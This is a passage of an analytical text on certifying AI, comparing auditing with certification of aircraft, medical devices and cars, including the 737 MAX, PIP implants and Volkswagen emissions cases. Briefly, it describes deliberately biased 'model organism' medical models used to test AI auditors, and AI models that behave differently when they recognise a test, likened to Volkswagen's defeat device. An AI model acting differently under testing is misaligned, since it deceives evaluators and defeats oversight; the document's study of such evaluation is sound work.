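z = (laboratory's result − known value) / accepted spread

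This z measures how far a result is from the right answer, unlike the z in the formula for d′. If the accepted spread is 1.2 micrograms, a laboratory that reports 13 micrograms gets a score of 2.5. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and a laboratory with a score beyond 3 must find out what went wrong.

An organiser could do the same with AI by sending several laboratories the same version of the stadium software and having each collect 1,000 independent cases to test it on. If a very large earlier test had established a miss rate of 5%, chance alone would give the laboratories' results a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. A laboratory that reported 8% would be more than four standard deviations above the established rate, and would probably have interpreted the application domain differently or made a mistake.

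Testing whether auditors can find faults requires products with known faults. For *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers trained medical AI models to have particular biases, including one involving patients' race, and tested AI auditing agents on them. Each agent began with ten examples, three of which showed the bias, and could investigate further until its budget ran out. It then had to call the model biased or clean, or declare the evidence inconclusive. Another AI model compared the agent's explanation with the true bias. Human auditors could take the same kind of test.

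### A trial with planted faults

To test whether a course works, researchers could recruit 200 people with audit experience but no background in machine learning. They would randomly choose half to take the course immediately, and the rest would take it after the trial. Everyone would then assess the same ten case files, each containing a product's test results, a description of its training data and a record of later changes.

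Most files would contain planted faults, such as repeated applicants, a test too small for its conclusion, or a pass mark that the company lowered after seeing the score. Some files would have no faults, and others would include harmless oddities, such as a deliberately large sample from a small group, so that an auditor couldn't get a perfect score by objecting to everything. People who don't teach the course should write the files, since teachers might plant only the faults they had covered. The graders shouldn't know which auditors had taken the course.

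For each group, the researchers would report the share of planted faults found, the number of false alarms, d′, and kappa for agreement between auditors. If individual detection rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, 100 auditors per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement. A repeat test six months later would show how much the auditors had forgotten.

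Case files can't reproduce the pressure of a real audit, where the client pays the auditor and may object to a bad result. Under that pressure, even a well-trained auditor may find a fault and leave it out of her report. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when the rules on payment and checking changed.

The trial also couldn't show whether trained auditors' certificates are better at predicting failures in use. Inspection scores can be poor predictors. Ho cites a study of more than 120,000 restaurant inspections in New York in which one routine score had virtually no power to predict later results. To test prediction for AI, researchers would have to follow certified products for a year or more. Suppose 5% of products approved by untrained auditors had a serious failure within a year, compared with 3% of those approved by trained ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference,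 researchers would need about 1,500 certified products in each group and reliable reports of their failures. According to estimates published in 2026, fewer than 400 organisations had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

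## How aircraft, medical devices and cars are certified

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars have decades of experience comparing thousands of certified products with their later failures, which AI certifiers can't yet do. The regulators in these three industries differ in what they certify and whom they trust to sign.

| Field | What the assessor examines | Who signs | After a failure |
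|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The design of an aircraft type, its safety analysis and its software records | The aviation authority, partly through the manufacturer's own staff | Independent investigation, compulsory repairs or grounding |
| Medical devices, EU | The maker's quality system and technical documentation | A notified body, for all but the simplest devices | Incident reports, recall, suspended certificate |
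| Medical devices, US | The application, with clinical trials for the riskiest devices | The FDA | Incident reports, recall |
| Cars, EU | A vehicle type, in crash, brake and emissions tests | A national approval authority | Recall, withdrawn approval |
| Cars, US safety rules | Whatever the maker thinks it needs to show compliance | The manufacturer | Government investigation, recall |

### One failure in a billion flight hours

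Aviation engineers start by asking what would happen if a function of the aircraft failed, and the answer determines how often it may fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the scale of severity in its guidance circular *AC 25.1309-1B*. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has a matching scale of levels, each with its own number of objectives for developers to meet.

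| Worst effect of a failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Checked by someone independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| Major: much more work, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |

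*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains where the last probability comes from. Suppose a type of airliner has a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. If each of ten subsystems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes. For none to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours.

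The margin is smaller than it sounds. If all 100 failures were exactly as likely as the limit allows, this fleet would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one of them, and a popular type has thousands of aircraft. The FAA therefore treats the numbers as an aid to judgement. It also requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and its guidance requires that no such failure be catastrophic.

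### Why testing can't reach that figure

Engineers can combine the measured failure rates of physical parts, such as pumps and cables, to estimate how often a system will fail. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes that were there from the start and that certain inputs trigger. A tester could in principle run the software and count its failures.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long that would take. It assumes a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a reliable estimate.

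Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were fixed, but the 23rd would take 340,000 years to appear.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the same program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion. But Rushby cites experiments and theory showing that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Three neural networks trained on the same photographs probably would too.

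Despite these results, performance tests remain an option for most AI products. Rushby estimates that random testing can practically verify failure rates down to about one in 10,000, and testers have used this method on a nuclear reactor's protection system. A hiring tool or a scratch detector needs nothing stricter. The aviation argument against relying on tests applies to AI whose rare errors could kill many people.

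### What DO-178C checks instead

Since nobody can measure such rates, aviation authorities look at how carefully the developers worked. Under DO-178C, developers write down what the software must do, trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and trace each line of code back to a requirement. They test every requirement and check which parts of the code the tests exercised. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checking.

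Suppose a warning should sound if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. At level B, two tests of this decision are enough, one in which the warning sounds and one in which it doesn't. At level A, the tester must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: gear up below 500 feet, gear down below 500 feet, and gear up above 500 feet.

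A DO-178C review examines the product much more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which the auditor may never look at the code. Still, nobody has shown that meeting the additional objectives for a higher software level produces the reliability that level stands for. Rushby asked how eight more objectives in an earlier edition, DO-178B, could reduce the failure rate from one in 100,000 hours to one in 10 million. In the current edition, level B has seven more objectives than level C, and level A adds two more, which are supposed to justify another hundredfold improvement.

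Rushby adopts an answer that Littlewood, another researcher on software reliability, had proposed nearly a decade earlier: careful development supports a different claim, namely that the software may contain no faults at all. If it has none, it never fails, so

probability of failure ≤ probability that the software has any fault

An assessor who is 99.9% confident that a small program is faultless can put its chance of failing at no more than one in 1,000. That confidence is a judgement, though a detailed record of checks gives it some basis.

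This argument doesn't help with a neural network. A scratch detector with a certified error rate of 6% certainly has faults, so the right-hand side is 1 and the formula is useless. The assessor has to go back to measuring how often such a system fails.

Aircraft often pair a complicated system that does the work with a much simpler monitor that takes over when something looks unsafe. Rushby reports a proof that the assessor may multiply the first system's failure rate by the chance that the monitor has a fault to get the rate of dangerous failures. A network that fails once in 10,000 cases, paired with a monitor that has a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty, would fail dangerously about once in 10 million cases. The method requires a simple rule that can recognise a dangerous output, such as an altitude the aircraft can't reach. It doesn't work for deciding whether a blur in a photograph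 is a pedestrian, because developers use a network for that when they can't write such a rule.

### Machine learning in the cockpit

DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. One test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, so the coverage measure no longer helps engineers find untested code. Engineers also can't trace any individual parameter to a requirement.

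The three engineers work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which want one process accepted on both sides of the Atlantic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began by writing general guidance. The agency wants developers to show that their data represents the conditions of use, and to quantify how much worse the network might perform on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained before installation on examples with known answers, and none at software levels A or B. A developer can't avoid these restrictions by calling the network a minor part of a bigger system.

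EASA has yet to turn this guidance into binding rules. It published its first proposal, on the trustworthiness of AI, on 10 November 2025 and took public comments until March (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had still not issued its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to separate areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance for automation that runs when the human user is remote or absent, and for networks that learn by trial and error.

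The technical standard is late as well. The American standards organisation SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together, as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page now lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting documents. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes the regulators, couldn't agree on guidance for A and B.

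The FAA started with a real product, a small neural network that Collins Aerospace asked it to consider. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who is free to ignore the advice. Collins chose a level D function so that both sides could work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at risk. They agreed on a method, and they held the network to the full requirements even though it was only one component.

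The two regulators also disagree about what kind of evidence counts. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished network. The FAA has relied on process assurance for ordinary software for decades, but for machine learning it wants requirements and measurements for the network itself, covering properties such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside its intended conditions.

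### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In each crash, the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Under the FAA's rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, yet MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The rule didn't prevent this because Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. During development, Boeing also increased the amount MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

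Boeing handled much of the certification work itself. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. Davis and colleagues trace the crashes to poor integration, saying that Boeing updated the control software without adequate review and that pilots hadn't learned to counter its errors.

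MCAS largely worked as specified. According to Rushby, wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failures in safety-critical software, and checking code against a wrong requirement will not reveal the mistake. Boeing made its most damaging decision earlier, when it rated how severe an MCAS failure would be, because that rating determined how much evidence everyone else would ask for.

Delegation can be acceptable, and without it the FAA would have to hire thousands of engineers. But the manufacturer shouldn't decide how bad a failure would be. AI law often leaves that judgment to the manufacturer, as in the AI Act's exemption for systems that play only a minor part in decisions.

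Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Congress tightened the rules on delegation. In its revised circular, the FAA also asks for clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. The earlier assumption about pilots' response times had been wrong.

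### Medical devices on two continents

In the EU, the maker of a pacemaker chooses and pays a notified body, which examines riskier devices more thoroughly. In the United States, the maker applies to the FDA, a public agency. It pays the FDA a fee too, but it can't take its application elsewhere if it expects the FDA to be stricter.

A public regulator doesn't necessarily ask for more evidence. Most moderate-risk devices, including nearly all those with AI, reach the American market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial. Raji and colleagues write that for AI devices, the FDA has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data. The FDA does have an advantage after the sale, because it collects incident reports from manufacturers and hospitals in a public database and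 can compare similar devices from different makers.

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) showed how the European arrangement can fail. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and reviewed its implant design, which specified a medical-grade silicone. For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. In that time TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or tested an implant.

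In March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, French government inspectors found the industrial silicone at the factory. Around 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

Courts took much longer to settle whether the notified body should also pay. A German woman sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't buying enough approved silicone. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed her claim. But the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent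 in 2021, in a case that some 2,700 women had joined.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was. She comes by appointment, reads what the company gives her and seldom tests the product. Comparing PIP's purchases with its sales might have exposed the company, and doing so requires no knowledge of chemistry. It is ordinary audit work, like comparing two lists of application numbers at the hiring-tool company. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples.

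### Waiting for a notified body

The 2017 regulation also required notified bodies to reapply for designation under stricter rules, and many didn't. At the peak, about 80 notified bodies worked under the old law. Only around 20 had the new designation when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, and about 50 had it by 2025.

Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, according to the European Commission, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire in 2023 and the first months of 2024. Getting a new one typically took 13 to 18 months. Hospitals warned of shortages, and in 2023 lawmakers extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

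The AI Act's duties for medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, five months before that second date, so notified bodies will have to start assessing AI during the final rush, often with the same staff. Manufacturers could apply early, but the standards they would need are mostly unfinished. Experience with medical devices suggests that lawmakers respond to a shortage of assessors by postponing the deadline, as they have already done once for AI.

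### Cars, and a distance nobody can drive in advance

In Europe and many other countries, a car maker has to get a government authority's approval, called type approval, before selling a new model. A technical service tests sample cars, and the authority checks that the factory keeps building them the same way. Countries that have signed a 1958 UN agreement accept one another's approvals of brakes, lights and other parts.

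In the United States, by contrast, the manufacturer declares that its cars meet the federal standards and starts selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some and tests them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall. This lets cars reach buyers sooner, but some faults are found only after the cars are on the road. The system depends on the regulator having money for test cars and on drivers noticing that something is wrong. A job applicant rejected by faulty software has no comparable way of noticing the fault.

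Both systems were built for properties that a laboratory can test quickly, such as stopping distance. Safe driving is harder to test. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. In the United States, there were then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier for the stadium software, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

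That is the easiest version of the test. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Large fleets have since shortened the time needed somewhat. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. But it collected them after it had begun carrying passengers, and it kept updating the software, so the total covers many versions. Crashes with injuries are more common than deaths, so testers can get an answer sooner by counting them, if they assume that a car that avoids injury crashes also avoids fatal ones.

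### The diesel cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers, so its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the test follows a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected these signs, it turned the emission controls fully on. It turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

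The cars had passed in both Europe and the United States. In the United States, emissions need government approval in advance, although safety does not. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the boot and driving. The American authorities made the case public in September 2015, and Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests is the clearest precedent for AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote it deliberately, whereas a model may learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Europe responded by adding tests on ordinary roads, where the route, traffic and weather vary, and by checking more cars already in use. Testing a model on random cases drawn after training serves the same purpose, though a model that can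 tell a tester's request from a customer's may still pass by behaving differently for the tester.

### UN rules on automated driving

The UN's first binding rules for self-driving cars date from 2020. They covered motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. The car has to pass track and road tests, and its maker has to pass an audit of how it manages safety.

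In January 2026 a UN working group agreed on a much broader draft regulation, which covers automated driving systems in general. Manufacturers would have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for the places where it will drive. Assessors would audit the company's safety management, test the car, and follow its record after sale. The UN forum for vehicle rules scheduled its vote for June, and approval then would let the regulation take effect in early 2027. It is unclear whether that timetable held.

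### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI already has some of the things these industries rely on, none of which aviation had when it began. ISO has published a management standard for AI, accredited laboratories test biometric systems, and companies such as BSI and DEKRA have long experience certifying other products.

The main thing AI lacks is a record of failures. After a plane crash, investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer recover the flight recorder and publish the causes, and regulators can order every operator to make the same repair. Raji and colleagues mention that American crash investigators have already examined self-driving cars, so some AI products benefit from such investigations. No such investigators examine the failures of a hiring tool or a refund agent. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems,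 but it will be years before anyone can use those reports to set a pass mark.

AI designs also change too fast for experience to build up. An aircraft type may fly for 33 years, as in Rushby's example, so what investigators learn in the fifth year helps for the other 28. A company that retrains its model every three months may have replaced the faulty version before anyone understands the fault. To deal with this, the FAA limits its first approvals to networks that stay fixed in service, and the FDA authorises planned changes in advance.

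Engineers know roughly where and how fast metal cracks under repeated load, so they can make a part thicker than it needs to be and inspect it before a crack becomes dangerous. Several of the FAA's principles for safe design carry over to AI, including backup systems, warnings to the crew and isolating one part's failure from the rest. The safety margin doesn't carry over, because no one knows how to build a neural network with twice the strength it needs, and an input that looks harmless to a person can make it fail without warning.

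Auditors' access to information is a more ordinary gap, and easier to close. In every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed, the auditor had some way to see confidential information, by entering the premises or reading the accounts. AI auditors often have to negotiate for this access. They also tend to test at the wrong level. In aviation, system audits have to look for a fault at the level where it occurs, so finding a fault in how parts work together requires testing the whole aircraft. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

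### What each side can claim

DO-178C is a weaker precedent for certifying a company's management than it looks. It does show that aviation relies on process where it can't measure, but it ties that process to one product, down to the line of code. PIP, by contrast, had a certified quality system, but no one tested the filling in its implants.

The diesel case supports certifying products on measured performance, because a road test exposed what years of approvals had missed. The FAA's doubts about the draft standard for machine learning also support this approach. RAND's mileage estimate is evidence against it, but only for products whose failures are both deadly and rare. Most of the AI that companies now want to certify makes mistakes often enough for testers to count them.

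Modern practice in all three fields looks most like a catalogue of methods. The FAA combines calculations with engineering judgement, and EASA's proposed framework covers assurance, explainability, human oversight and ethics. The UN rules likewise combine an audit, tests and monitoring, presumably because each had failed somewhere when used alone. The AI catalogues lack the first step in aviation, an agreed scale that sets the acceptable probability of a failure according to the harm it can do.

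Sceptics can point to the MAX, PIP and Volkswagen scandals, in which the assessors relied on what the manufacturers chose to reveal. Accident investigators, government inspectors and university researchers, none of them chosen by the manufacturers, found the truth. But regulators kept certification and made it stricter, and we can't tell from the scandals how many dangerous designs it had stopped. The sceptics' best precedent is probably EASA's refusal, for now, to certify neural networks at the two most critical software levels, after it found no accepted way to assess them.
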